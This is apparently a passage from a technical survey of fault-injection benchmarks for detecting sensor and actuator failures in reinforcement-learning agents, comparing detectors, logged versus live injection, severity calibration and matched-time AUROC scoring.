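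The RIQN was compared with three simpler predictors: a version that averages its samples at each step, a recurrent network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and reads a fixed window of past observations. Memory appears to help, since replacing the RIQN's memory with a fixed window lowered its AUROC, averaged over all eight faults, from 0.890 to 0.783 on Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 on Ant.

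### Results for each sensor fault

At a one-step horizon, the RIQN's AUROC averaged over the four sensor faults was at least 0.979 on six of the seven tasks, while the random forest scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on those six. On Walker2D, the random forest scored 0.996 and the RIQN only 0.740, and Danesh and Fern do not discuss why. The RIQN's averages are hard to reconcile with their finding on drift, because the average of 1.000 reported for Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant is possible only if the RIQN detected drift perfectly too.

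Faults that changed physics or actions were harder to detect than sensor faults. Averaged over the four predictors, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.84 for the others.

Danesh and Fern turned scores into alarms with the cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which adds up the amounts by which the score exceeds a small allowance and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With the RIQN, the average time to alarm for sensor faults was between 3.4 and 7.3 steps, but false alarms may explain some of that apparent speed. On CartPole, 17% of clean steps triggered an alarm. At that rate, independent false alarms alone would produce an alarm after about six steps on average, close to the RIQN's 5.1. The RIQN also took 5.1 steps on LunarLander, but its speed there is more convincing because the false-alarm rate was 7%, which gives 14 steps by the same calculation. Danesh and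 Fern consider false-alarm rates of around 10% far too high for practical use.

Haider and colleagues later ran PEDM on the same sensor faults but could not reproduce the original results. The average rewards differ between the two sets of experiments. Each cell lists Danesh and Fern's figure first, then Haider and colleagues' figure. Higher is better, including for Acrobot's negative rewards.

| Task | No fault | Noise | Shutdown | Calibration | Drift |
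|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −79 / −81 | −91 / −191 | −92 / −96 | −93 / −101 | −99 / −80 |
| CartPole | 500 / 500 | 448 / 311 | 429 / 296 | 424 / 381 | 438 / 468 |
| LunarLander | 214 / 222 | 186 / −129 | 124 / 30 | 148 / 136 | 129 / 193 |
| Ant | 3297 / 3293 | 2172 / 1882 | 2195 / 1863 | 2190 / 2221 | 2186 / 3173 |
| HalfCheetah | 2821 / 2824 | 2101 / 2011 | 2028 / 1003 | 2151 / 2164 | 2002 / 2807 |
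| Hopper | 2678 / 2658 | 1928 / 1320 | 1929 / 1244 | 1951 / 1558 | 1777 / 2599 |
| Walker2D | 2241 / 2238 | 1665 / 1511 | 1732 / 1095 | 1689 / 1413 | 1708 / 2217 |

On HalfCheetah, drift reduced the reward by 29% in the original study and by less than 1% in the replication. The smaller loss is more plausible if the drift constant means what it appears to mean. In the original study, four very different faults also each reduced Ant's reward by almost exactly a third, which is odd. Each team trained its own policies, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. In LunarLander, the same noise slightly reduced the original policy's reward but made the replication's policy fail outright, even though both policies earned similar rewards without a fault.

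Danesh and Fern show AUROC for individual faults only in a chart. Haider and colleagues give PEDM's values:

| Task | Noise | Shutdown | Calibration | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CartPole | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
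| Walker2D | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

PEDM detects noise almost perfectly in every environment, but it detects drift perfectly only on Acrobot, whose drift constant is 25 times the next largest. Haider and colleagues consider the missed drift tolerable because it hardly affected the reward. That is reasonable for an agent whose episode ends after 1,000 steps, but a sensor on a real machine keeps drifting, and an alarm would be useful before the error grows large enough to matter.

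### The nine faults of OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues demonstrate their nine faults on LunarLander. Five change only the recorded observations after a fault-free episode has finished, and four act on the simulator while the policy is controlling the lander.

| Name in the benchmark | What changes after onset | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | random noise on every channel | sensor |
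| State feature dropout | channels drop to zero at random steps | sensor |
| Correlation break | some channels' readings change places in time | sensor |
| Regime switch | readings shift and spread out | sensor |
| Observation delay | the agent's log shows old observations | sensor |
| Stuck actuator | the engines repeat an old command | actuator |
| Dynamics scaling | each change of state is larger than it should be | physics |
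| Action-conditioned dynamics | the same, but only when the main engine fires | physics |
| Gradual drift | the scaling grows over 200 steps, then stays constant | physics |

Two of the names are misleading to engineers. "Gradual drift" represents mechanical wear, such as a joint that stiffens, rather than sensor drift. The sensors report the resulting motion correctly.

A "stuck actuator" also differs from a frozen sensor. When the lander's engine sticks, the height channel keeps changing and reports the motion correctly, so its readings lack the zero spread that a window detector could use to identify a frozen channel. Results for one fault therefore cannot replace results for the other.

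Kernel density estimation did best on the stuck actuator, with a matched-time AUROC of 0.919. It is a marginal detector that gives a high score to readings far from most clean ones. It responds to the unusual positions and speeds that the lander reaches after its engine has not followed the policy's commands for a while, so Mittag and colleagues warn against concluding that it recognises actuator faults.

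The correlation break is the least realistic of the sensor faults. Mittag and colleagues meant it to imitate cross-talk between sensors, or a software error that confuses which reading belongs to which signal. The injector shuffles the readings within each affected channel in time, and the severity sets the share of channels affected. But a software error that swapped height and tilt would put tilt values in the height channel, while shuffling leaves only heights there, in the wrong order. Some of those heights come from later in the episode, so no real sensor could have reported them yet. The fault does test whether a detector notices when readings no longer follow from one another, and the window detector separated it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

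The regime switch comes closest to a bias. At severity $\sigma$, it shifts the readings by $2\sigma$ standard deviations and multiplies their variance by $1 + 2\sigma$, so at severity 0.5 the readings move by one standard deviation and their variance doubles. Because it shifts the whole observation and widens its spread, it is much easier to detect than a small constant error on one sensor. Kernel density estimation reached an AUROC of 0.997 on it and raised an alarm immediately.

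### What the benchmarks borrow from engineering and what they omit

The benchmarks adopt the names and formulas of several standard sensor faults, and the practice of injecting them at a known moment. Danesh and Fern choose that moment at random, so the faults occur in different phases of the task. Mittag and colleagues set it at a third of the maximum episode length, so every LunarLander fault begins at step 166.

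None of the benchmarks bases its mix of faults on how often each fault occurs in real sensors. *OOD-RL-Bench* ranks detectors by their average score over nine equally weighted faults, and PEDM comes first with 0.874, ahead of the window detector with 0.839. But PEDM was best on only four of the nine faults, and the window detector was best on three others. The window detector would be the better choice for a machine whose usual sensor failures were noise and dropout.

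The fault sizes are not based on measured failures either. *Anomalous RL Environments* describes its faults as resembling real-world changes, but the constants come from tests of what the policies could withstand. Mittag and colleagues more cautiously call their live faults "LunarLander-specific proxy interventions". They acknowledge that their numbers come from one task and one policy, and that other machines would need their own severity scales.

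The benchmarks also inject one fault at a time, although a failing power supply could cut off one sensor and add noise to another. Once a fault begins, the injection stays on until the end of the episode. Under dropout in *OOD-RL-Bench*, each channel can return to normal at the next step, but the gaps are independent of one another. A loose connector would more likely fail for a while, recover and fail again. The software already has a setting for when a fault ends, so a test of recovery would need little new code.

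The main results omit coverage, the share of faults a detector catches, and AUROC is a poor substitute. On gradual drift, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.869 but an average time to alarm of 326 steps, where a miss counts as 334. It ranked faulty steps above clean ones fairly well but hardly ever raised a timely alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses 20 episodes per fault, which also limits how precisely coverage can be estimated. Even if a detector caught all 20 faults, the 95% Wilson interval for its coverage would run from 84% to 100%. If it caught every fault in Danesh and Fern's 1,000 episodes per fault, the interval would narrow to between 99.6% and 100%, but they report only the average time to alarm.

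Finally, the benchmarks do not test whether a detector can locate the broken sensor. Danesh and Fern predict each channel with its own network, and the detector Aljaafari and colleagues propose computes an anomaly score for each channel, but both then combine the channels into one number. Since the experimenter knows which channels the injector corrupted, a benchmark could check how often the highest-scoring channel is one of them. This would work for Danesh and Fern's faults, which affect only a few channels, but not for the noise in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which corrupts all eight channels at once.

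## Applying a fault to the recorded log or to the live agent

An experimenter can corrupt sensor readings at two points. In logged injection, the policy completes a clean episode, and the experimenter alters the recorded observations afterwards. In live injection, the experimenter alters each observation during the episode, before the policy reads it. With $x_t$ for the true reading and $y_t$ for the corrupted one, the policy chooses its action from different inputs:

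$$\text{logged: } a_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad \text{live: } a_t = \pi(y_t).$$

The detector receives $y_t$ and $a_t$ either way, but only a live fault can change what the machine does.

Danesh and Fern applied their sensor faults to the live agent, whereas Mittag and colleagues applied all of theirs to the recorded log in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The six-task study also applies its sensor faults to the log, so three of its four main faults never reach the policy.

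### The case for logged injection

Logged and live injection can both give every detector the same corrupted episode. Mittag and colleagues argue that logged injection does this, so differences between detectors cannot come from differences in how the policy responded. The same holds for live injection if an experimenter records one live episode and passes the recording to every detector, which is possible because the detectors score each episode after it has finished and never influence the policy. The benchmark already does this with its actuator and physics faults, which run live.

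The main advantage of logged injection is that the faulty episode and its clean twin share every true state and action, so any difference in score comes from the corrupted readings alone. After a live fault, their states and actions diverge, and a detector may be responding to the machine's unusual position instead of the sensor error. Logged injection also takes little compute, because one stored episode can be reused for every fault.

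In the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues argue for running actuator faults live because editing a log afterwards would leave the recorded states inconsistent with the executed actions. Logged sensor faults have a similar problem, because the policy chose its actions from readings that the log no longer contains. In a live run, the policy would read the faulty sensor, and each action would follow from the reading recorded with it. A detector that learns which actions normally accompany which observations can exploit the mismatch in an edited log, and the six-task study includes one that scores these pairs.

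Injecting a fault into the recorded log is realistic when the fault affects only the detector's copy of the readings. For example, if a drone flies on good readings but its radio link corrupts the copy sent to a monitor on the ground, the fault doesn't affect the policy's actions. A broken sensor that feeds the policy is different because its readings can change those actions.

### A CartPole episode in both modes

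Let $\theta_t$ be the pole's angle in degrees, positive to the right, and $\omega_t$ its angular velocity in degrees per second. Near upright, CartPole with its default settings behaves approximately like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.02\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.32\,\theta_t - 16.8\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. Pushing the cart right swings the pole left. Take a simple policy that pushes right when $\theta_t + 0.2\,\omega_t$ is positive and left otherwise.

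When the fault starts, the pole leans 2 degrees to the right and is swinging back at 20 degrees per second. The angular-velocity channel then drops to zero and stays there. The table gives the true values. In both modes, the detector receives the true angle and an angular velocity of 0.

| Steps after onset | Logged: angle | Logged: velocity | Logged: push | Live: angle | Live: velocity | Live: push |
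|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −20.0 | left | 2.0 | −20.0 | right |
| 1 | 1.6 | −2.6 | right | 1.6 | −36.2 | right |
| 2 | 1.5 | −18.8 | left | 0.9 | −52.4 | right |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1.6 | right | −0.2 | −69.0 | left |
| 4 | 1.1 | −18.0 | left | −1.6 | −52.2 | left |

In the logged episode, the policy received the real velocity and pushed left to slow the swing. The live policy receives readings of a pole that leans right but isn't moving, so it pushes right and speeds up the swing. It keeps reacting too late. In this simplified model, the pole swings to 3.8 degrees on the left, then 6.6 degrees on the right, and passes the 12-degree limit 33 steps after the fault begins.

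The choice of mode changes the detector's task. One residual that exposes this fault compares the change in angle with the change that the velocity reading implies. Over the first four transitions it is −0.40, −0.05, −0.38 and −0.03 degrees in the logged episode, and −0.40, −0.72, −1.05 and −1.38 in the live one. The live fault is easier to see because the policy's mistakes make the pole move faster, but the detector has only 33 steps before the pole falls. In the log the pole stays up, so a detector that needs 50 steps still gets credit for an alarm. The log also contains the mismatch described above, since at steps 0, 2 and 4 it pairs a reading with a push that the policy would not have chosen from that reading.

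Neither study by Mittag and colleagues applies the same sensor fault to both the recorded log and the live agent, so their results do not show how far the logged scores would hold for the live agent.

### A wrapper for live injection

A wrapper is a piece of code that sits between the simulator and the policy. This one corrupts chosen channels from a set onset for a set duration:

```
reset(seed):
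    x = env.reset(seed)
    t = 0
    rng = new_generator(fault_seed)
    buffer = [copy(x)]                # true readings only
    y = copy(x)
    return y

step(action):
    x, reward, ended = env.step(action)
    t = t + 1
    buffer.append(copy(x))
    y_next = copy(x)
    if onset <= t < onset + duration:
        y_next[channels] = fault(buffer, t, rng)[channels]
    save(y, action, y_next, x, reward)
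    y = y_next
    return y, reward, ended
```

The function `fault` sets the type of failure. It returns `buffer[t]` plus a random number for noise, zero for a dropped channel, `buffer[onset - 1]` (the last good reading) for a frozen sensor, and `buffer[t - d]` for a delay of $d$ steps. The onset must be at least 1 for a frozen sensor and at least $d$ for a delay, so that the buffer holds the required reading. A duration longer than the episode makes the fault permanent, and a shorter one tests recovery.

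The fault needs its own random generator. If it drew from the simulator's, it would change every later random event, and the faulty episode would differ from its clean twin for reasons unrelated to the sensor. The two episodes should also share any random draws in the policy. In the six-task study, these include the 5% of discrete actions that Mittag and colleagues make random and the small disturbances they add to the MuJoCo tasks.

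Two checks catch most mistakes in the wrapper. A fault of size zero should reproduce the clean episode exactly, as Mittag and colleagues confirmed for their injectors. A faulty episode should also match the clean one until the fault begins. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes a robot's surroundings mid-task, enforces this by replaying the clean run's actions until the disturbance begins. The recorded actions and gripper positions before the disturbance matched in all 900 pairs of runs. The benchmark's sensor fault adds noise to the camera images and hides 8% or 16% of each image.

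*LIBERO-MAX* also illustrates two timing problems. Its robot policy reads new images only once every 30 steps, so a camera can fail up to 29 steps before the policy reads a bad image. Some episodes also end before the event that triggers the fault. The benchmark includes these episodes in its totals to avoid selecting only runs that lasted long enough for the fault to begin, but they contain no fault for a detector to find. A detection benchmark should therefore report how many episodes ended before the fault began.

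### Errors that distort the test

**Corrupting the current observation but not the next one.** Many logs store each transition as a current observation, an action and a next observation, so most readings appear twice. Suppose the cart's position has a constant bias $b$. In a correct log, the CartPole position residual is $b$ at the onset and zero afterwards. If the experimenter corrupts only the current observations, the residual is $-b$ at every step, and a fault that should be hard to detect becomes obvious. The same mistake makes independent noise harder to detect, because each residual then contains one noisy position instead of two. Drawing fresh noise for each copy is also wrong, since both copies record the same sensor reading. The next observation in each row should be identical to the current observation in the row below.

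**Injecting after normalisation.** Training code often rescales each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose Humanoid's torso height averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the sensor reading drops to zero before rescaling, the policy receives −26. A zero written after rescaling corresponds to a height of 1.3, so it simulates a sensor stuck at its average. The fault therefore belongs before the rescaling, and the mean and standard deviation should stay fixed during the test so that they don't adapt to the faulty readings and partly hide them.

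The simulator should use the true state to compute the reward and decide when the episode ends. If the injector writes a height of zero into Humanoid's state instead of the observation, the episode ends at once because the height is outside its permitted range, even though the figure was standing. Some environments return the same array that they use internally, so changing it in place can alter the physics by accident. The pseudocode makes copies to prevent this.

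When a sensor fault is applied to the live agent, the log should record the action that the policy chose from the corrupted reading. Copying actions from the paired clean run, or recomputing them from the true state, brings back the mismatch between readings and actions that occurs when a fault is added to a recorded log. Shifting the actions by one step misaligns every transition, including those before the fault starts. For a stuck actuator, the log should record the commanded action, because the executed action is consistent with the resulting motion and a transition detector given that action might miss the fault.

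### The real-world RL suite

Live injection also measures how much a sensor fault harms the agent. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents a suite of MuJoCo tasks for studying this harm. The suite can freeze a sensor at its last reading, which the five detection benchmarks cannot do, but it contains no detectors.

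The suite covers noise, delay, dropped channels and stuck channels. Each channel has its own chance of dropping to zero or sticking, and each fault lasts a set number of steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose three levels from wider sweeps, which went up to a delay of 20 steps, a noise standard deviation of 2.3, a fault probability of 0.7, and a fault duration of 50 steps.

| Fault | Easy | Medium | Hard |
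|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Observation delay | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
| Dropped channel, probability and length | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |
| Stuck channel, probability and length | 0.01, 1 step | 0.05, 5 steps | 0.1, 10 steps |

If a fault starts with probability $p$ on each healthy step and lasts $n$ steps, a channel is faulty for a fraction $pn/(pn + 1 - p)$ of the time. This fraction is 1% at the easy level, 21% at medium and 53% at hard. The suite's humanoid has 67 channels, so even at the easy level, at least one is dropped in about half of all steps.

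Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on four tasks with two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes and five random seeds each. Mean returns with all the suite's difficulties combined were as follows, with D4PG first and DMPO second:

| Level | Cartpole swing-up | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 / 859 | 983 / 978 | 999 / 998 | 934 / 788 |
| Easy | 482 / 464 | 514 / 474 | 788 / 568 | 103 / 1 |
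| Medium | 175 / 156 | 75 / 65 | 268 / 180 | 1 / 1 |
| Hard | 108 / 138 | 60 / 63 | 281 / 145 | 1 / 1 |

With the easy difficulties combined, D4PG lost 21% of its return on the quadruped and 89% on the humanoid. Each easy difficulty on its own left performance close to the best achievable, so small faults can do far more damage together than separately. But the combination also includes delayed, noisy and repeated actions, delayed rewards, changed physics and irrelevant extra channels, so the table does not show how much of the loss came from sensor faults.

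Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report their single-fault results in plots and prose. Dropped and stuck channels both reduced returns significantly, though at low levels stuck channels did less harm than dropped ones. Observation delays quickly lowered returns, about as much as action delays of the same length. Under observation delay, the reward as they describe it pairs an old state with a new action, so the reported return may differ slightly from what the body achieved.

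These agents also trained with the faults present. Their returns show how well an agent can learn with unreliable sensors, whereas a detector has to protect a policy that learned with good sensors, one of which then fails. The study applied only changes in physics to policies that had already been trained without disturbances.

### Policies under sensor failure in 2025 and 2026

*MEMBOT* (2025), which proposes a robot policy with a separate memory for missing observations, notes that few studies make sensor dropout their main experiment and that most ignore persistent outages. The recent evidence on sensor loss comes mainly from robots and machines outside the standard MuJoCo tasks.

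*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tests the switch from good to bad sensors most directly. It trains robot-arm policies on complete depth images, which record the distance to each point, and then deploys them on images with missing pixels. The policies differ in the network that processes the depth image. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

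| Missing pixels | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −3.6 | −6.4 | −10.1 |
| 2.0% | −10.9 | −17.1 | −28.4 |
| 64.3% | −16.8 | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Most of the damage had occurred by the time 2% of the pixels were missing. The networks that had extracted the most information from depth also lost the most. At the real camera's rate of missing pixels, the MoGe-2 policy's success rate was 27.1 points lower than that of a policy that had never had a depth sensor. The ResNet-18 policy's was 4.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* suggests that a policy learns during training how much to rely on a sensor and keeps relying on it that much after the sensor deteriorates.

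Training with missing sensors can reduce this reliance, but the result depends on how many are missing. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trains policies to control the shape of a plasma, the hot gas in a fusion reactor, while randomly removing some of 114 sensors. A policy trained with 10% of them missing had rarely trained with fewer than about 80 working sensors. It performed poorly when many more were missing, even if the remaining sensors were the most useful ones. Policies trained with at least half missing did best with fewer than all 114 sensors, so a fully working set can also be unfamiliar to a policy.

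The effect of a fault also depends on the policy's design. In *From Pixels to Cooperation Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), zeroing one agent's audio input on half the steps reduced the success rate from 91.4% to 85.2%. The success rate of a simpler model, which joins all inputs into one vector, fell to 30.9%. The paper attributes the gap to the better model's memory, which maintains an estimate of the situation while the sound is missing. But it says the simpler model also carries an internal state, so how each model combines its inputs may explain some of the gap.

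Noisy readings do not always cause a failure. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) tested a learned controller on a boat that collects floating waste. In field trials, noise in the boat's perception raised an angular error from 0.18 to 0.36 radians, but the boat still reached its target. Halving the thrust of one propeller lowered the success rate to 0.93.

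### Detectable faults and harmful faults

How easy a fault is to detect is separate from how much it harms the agent. In the live tests by Haider and colleagues, PEDM detected drift on Acrobot perfectly, although the drift did not reduce the policy's reward. An alarm for this drift would help a mechanic, but handing over control because of it would interrupt an agent that was still performing normally. Noise on LunarLander was equally easy to detect but made the policy fail.

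In those experiments, the faults that did serious damage were usually detectable. Every fault that lowered the reward by more than 15% of its clean value had an AUROC of at least 0.87. This result covers only the four faults tested, which did not include a constant bias, a frozen sensor or a delay.

A bias on LunarLander shows how a harmful fault can go undetected. Suppose the horizontal-position channel suddenly reads 0.5 too far to the left. Under live injection, the policy steers right until the reading is zero and lands 0.5 to the right of the target, beside the pad. The reading jumps once at the onset, but as the lander moves further off course, its readings look more like those of a perfect landing, and a marginal detector's score falls.

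Under logged injection, the same bias looks easy to detect. The lander comes down on the pad, but the altered log shows it resting 0.5 to the left until the episode ends. A marginal detector can flag those readings at every step. The detector would score a high AUROC on the logged test for a fault it would mostly miss on a live lander, and the recorded reward would not drop.

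## Setting the severity and comparing with a clean twin

A detector's AUROC depends on the severity of the injected fault, which the experimenter chooses. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues varied the severity of the fault that enlarges every change in the lander's state. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 at severity 0.1, 0.826 at 0.4 and 0.927 at 0.8. An experimenter who saw such scores before choosing a severity could make the same detector look poor or excellent.

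### Why equal severities are not equal faults

Both studies by Mittag and colleagues set the strength of a fault with a number $\sigma$ from 0 to 1, which each injector converts into its own unit:

| Fault | Setting at severity 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Noise | standard deviation half that of the clean channel |
| Dropout | 40% chance that a channel reads zero at each step |
| Regime switch | readings shift by one standard deviation and spread out |
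| Correlation break | half of the channels shuffled in time |
| Delay | readings five steps old |

A 40% chance of dropout and a delay of five steps have no common scale. The same fault also works differently across tasks. In LunarLander, a stuck actuator at severity 0.5 repeats an old command on about half of the steps. In HalfCheetah, the severity determines how many of the six joint torques freeze for the rest of the episode. A delay of five steps lasts 0.25 seconds in HalfCheetah but 0.075 seconds in Humanoid, because HalfCheetah's time steps are longer.

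Definitions can also differ between papers. For the regime switch at severity 0.5, the variance doubles in *OOD-RL-Bench* but quadruples in the six-task study, which multiplies it by $(1 + 2\sigma)^2$.

### Choosing severities without looking at detectors

For the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues fixed the severities before testing any detector. They injected each of the nine faults at a range of severities, using a pilot policy and 20 random seeds, and measured how much each setting changed the data. This change can be measured as the root-mean-square difference between the faulty readings and the clean twin's for a sensor fault, or as the difference between the commanded and executed actions for a stuck actuator. Neither calculation uses an anomaly score.

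Measured effects fluctuate, so a higher severity sometimes appears to do slightly less than a lower one. Mittag and colleagues smoothed out these reversals with isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing sequence closest to the measurements. If $e_i$ is the effect measured at the $i$-th severity, the fitted values $g_i$ solve

$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \dots \le g_m}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} (e_i - g_i)^2.$$

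Where the measurements already rise, the curve passes through them. Where they fall, it replaces the offending neighbours with their average, which creates a flat stretch, or plateau. An invented example:

| Severity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Fitted effect | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Severities 0.2 and 0.3 fall on the same plateau, so we have no reason from these data to treat them as different strengths. That leaves five distinct levels. Mittag and colleagues set five tiers at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could have in that task. Here the tiers would use severities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

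A tier is therefore a rank within one combination of task and fault, and the same tier can correspond to very different faults. Suppose the effect is the root-mean-square error and peaks at severity 1. For noise, the error grows in proportion to the severity, so the weakest tier adds noise with a fifth of the channel's normal standard deviation. For dropout, the error grows with the square root of the severity, so the weakest tier needs a severity of only 0.04, at which each channel reads zero on about 3% of steps. With LunarLander's eight channels, about 77% of the steps labelled faulty would contain no dropped reading.

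### The pairs that failed

The six tasks are LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and Breakout. Breakout is a miniature video game from the MinAtar collection. Its detectors read 128 numbers that a fixed random projection computes from the last four game screens, so none of its channels corresponds to a single sensor.

With nine faults, there were 54 pairs of task and fault, of which 39 passed:

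| Fault | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Dropout | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Regime switch | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Stuck actuator | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Correlation break | pass | few levels | pass | pass | pass | pass |
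| Delay | pass | reversal | reversal | reversal | reversal | pass |
| Dynamics scaling | pass | pass | unstable | unstable | unstable | pass |
| Gradual drift | pass | pass | unstable | unstable | unstable | pass |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | condition | pass | few levels | condition | few levels | pass |

"Few levels" means fewer than five plateaus appeared even on a finer grid. "Reversal" means the effect fell significantly as severity rose, which is why delay failed in four tasks. "Unstable" means strong settings broke the simulation numerically. "Condition" applies to the fault that acts only after certain actions, and means the policy chose those actions on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps.

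Only noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator passed on every task. Mittag and colleagues had required six faults per task, but only five passed on each of HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They lowered the minimum to four after seeing which pairs passed but before running any detector, so the change could not favour a particular detector. It also did not change which pairs passed.

The selection makes the averages look better than they would over all nine faults. Delay and action-conditioned dynamics each failed in four tasks, and they were also the two hardest faults to detect in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The tiers come from one pilot policy, so the same setting may affect the policies in the main experiment differently.

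### Scores that drift without a fault

An anomaly score can rise during an episode without a fault. A lander falls quickly, then brakes, touches down and rests, and a learned model may predict some of these phases less accurately than others. An experimenter who compares scores from after the fault starts with earlier scores from the same episode will count this rise as a response to the fault.

In the following invented example, a fault begins at step 4 and raises the score by 0.5:

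| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Faulty episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Comparing steps 4 to 6 with steps 1 to 3 of the faulty episode gives an AUROC of 1. The clean twin also gets 1 if the experimenter labels its last three steps as faulty, so the perfect score is not evidence of a fault.

Matched-time scoring compares the faulty episode's last three scores with the clean twin's last three. The faulty score is higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. If the fault had no effect, the AUROC would be 0.5.

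The example also shows a weakness of the method. The fault raised the score at every step, yet the AUROC is well below 1 because it pools all time steps, so the faulty score of 4.5 at step 4 ranks below the clean score of 5 at step 5. Drift no longer inflates the AUROC, but it can still hide a small fault. A detector can avoid this by subtracting the normal score for each time step before comparing scores. The faulty scores then become 0.5 and the clean ones 0, and the AUROC returns to 1.

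Mittag and colleagues measured the drift in LunarLander by labelling the later part of fault-free episodes as faulty. An AUROC far from 0.5 on these false labels is an artefact of timing. The worst case was the Lyapunov detector, with an AUROC of 0.812. It finds a similar stretch of clean data and scores how quickly the two paths separate.

| Detector | Compared within the episode | Compared with the clean twin |
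|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Lyapunov | 0.901 | 0.539 |

These are averages over all nine faults. The Lyapunov detector is close to chance when its scores are compared with those from the clean twin, although it seems nearly as good as PEDM within the episode. Drift can also make a comparison within the episode understate a detector's ability, as it would for kernel density estimation, which scored 0.376 on the false labels because its scores tended to fall.

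A simpler correction subtracts the AUROC on false labels from the ordinary AUROC and adds 0.5. But a detector that scored 1 on real faults and 0.67 on false labels would get only 0.83, even if the clean twin showed perfect separation. Mittag and colleagues report this correction only as a diagnostic.

In the six-task study, 8 of 15 detectors separated the false labels to a statistically significant degree. To check that a real signal remains under matched-time scoring, Mittag and colleagues randomly swapped the "faulty" and "clean" labels in blocks of 25 steps, 1,000 times. All 15 detectors separated the true labels better than would be expected by chance.

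Benchmarks for ordinary time series have an older form of this problem, which *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls run-to-failure bias. Machines often run until they break, so many recordings from Yahoo and NASA have their anomaly near the end, and a program that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right.

### Where a clean twin is available

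After a live fault, the machine and its clean twin may soon be in different states. For example, one lander may still be hovering when the other has landed. Matching the two runs by time therefore removes the drift they share but keeps all the effects of the fault, as Mittag and colleagues intended.

Software engineers also compare a faulty run with a fault-free one, which they call a golden run. Winter, Chan and colleagues point out that this comparison is unsound for multithreaded programs whose behavior varies between runs. *Beyond the golden run* finds that it also fails for systems whose main control loop has an irregular period. A simulator with fixed time steps and a controlled seed avoids both problems. A physical robot cannot have a clean twin of this kind because it cannot repeat an episode exactly.

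A detector in service can still allow for drift by changing its alarm threshold over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by vision-language-action models, sets the threshold at each step to

$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + b_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the mean score at step $t$ of successful runs and $b_t$ is a margin fitted to the same runs. This works best if episodes follow a similar schedule. If some landers touch down at step 200 and others at step 300, the mean at step 250 mixes resting craft with flying ones and describes neither well.

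### ACTI, a calibrated and smoothed transition detector

In the six-task study, Mittag and colleagues propose a detector called Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), which corrects for drift in a similar way. It uses two networks trained on clean episodes. The forward network takes the current observation and the action, and predicts the change to the next observation. The reverse network takes the next observation and the same action, and predicts the change back.

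Each network's errors are treated as normally distributed, which turns a prediction into a likelihood, $q_f$ for the forward network and $q_r$ for the reverse one. ACTI takes the difference of the log-likelihoods:

$$i_t = \log q_f(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) - \log q_r(o_t \mid o_{t+1}, a_t).$$

The idea was that some transitions are hard to predict in both directions, and that the subtraction would cancel this shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how far the difference lies from its normal value at that time step, and averages the last 20 results:

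$$z_t = \frac{\lvert i_t - \mu(t) \rvert}{s(t)}, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}.$$

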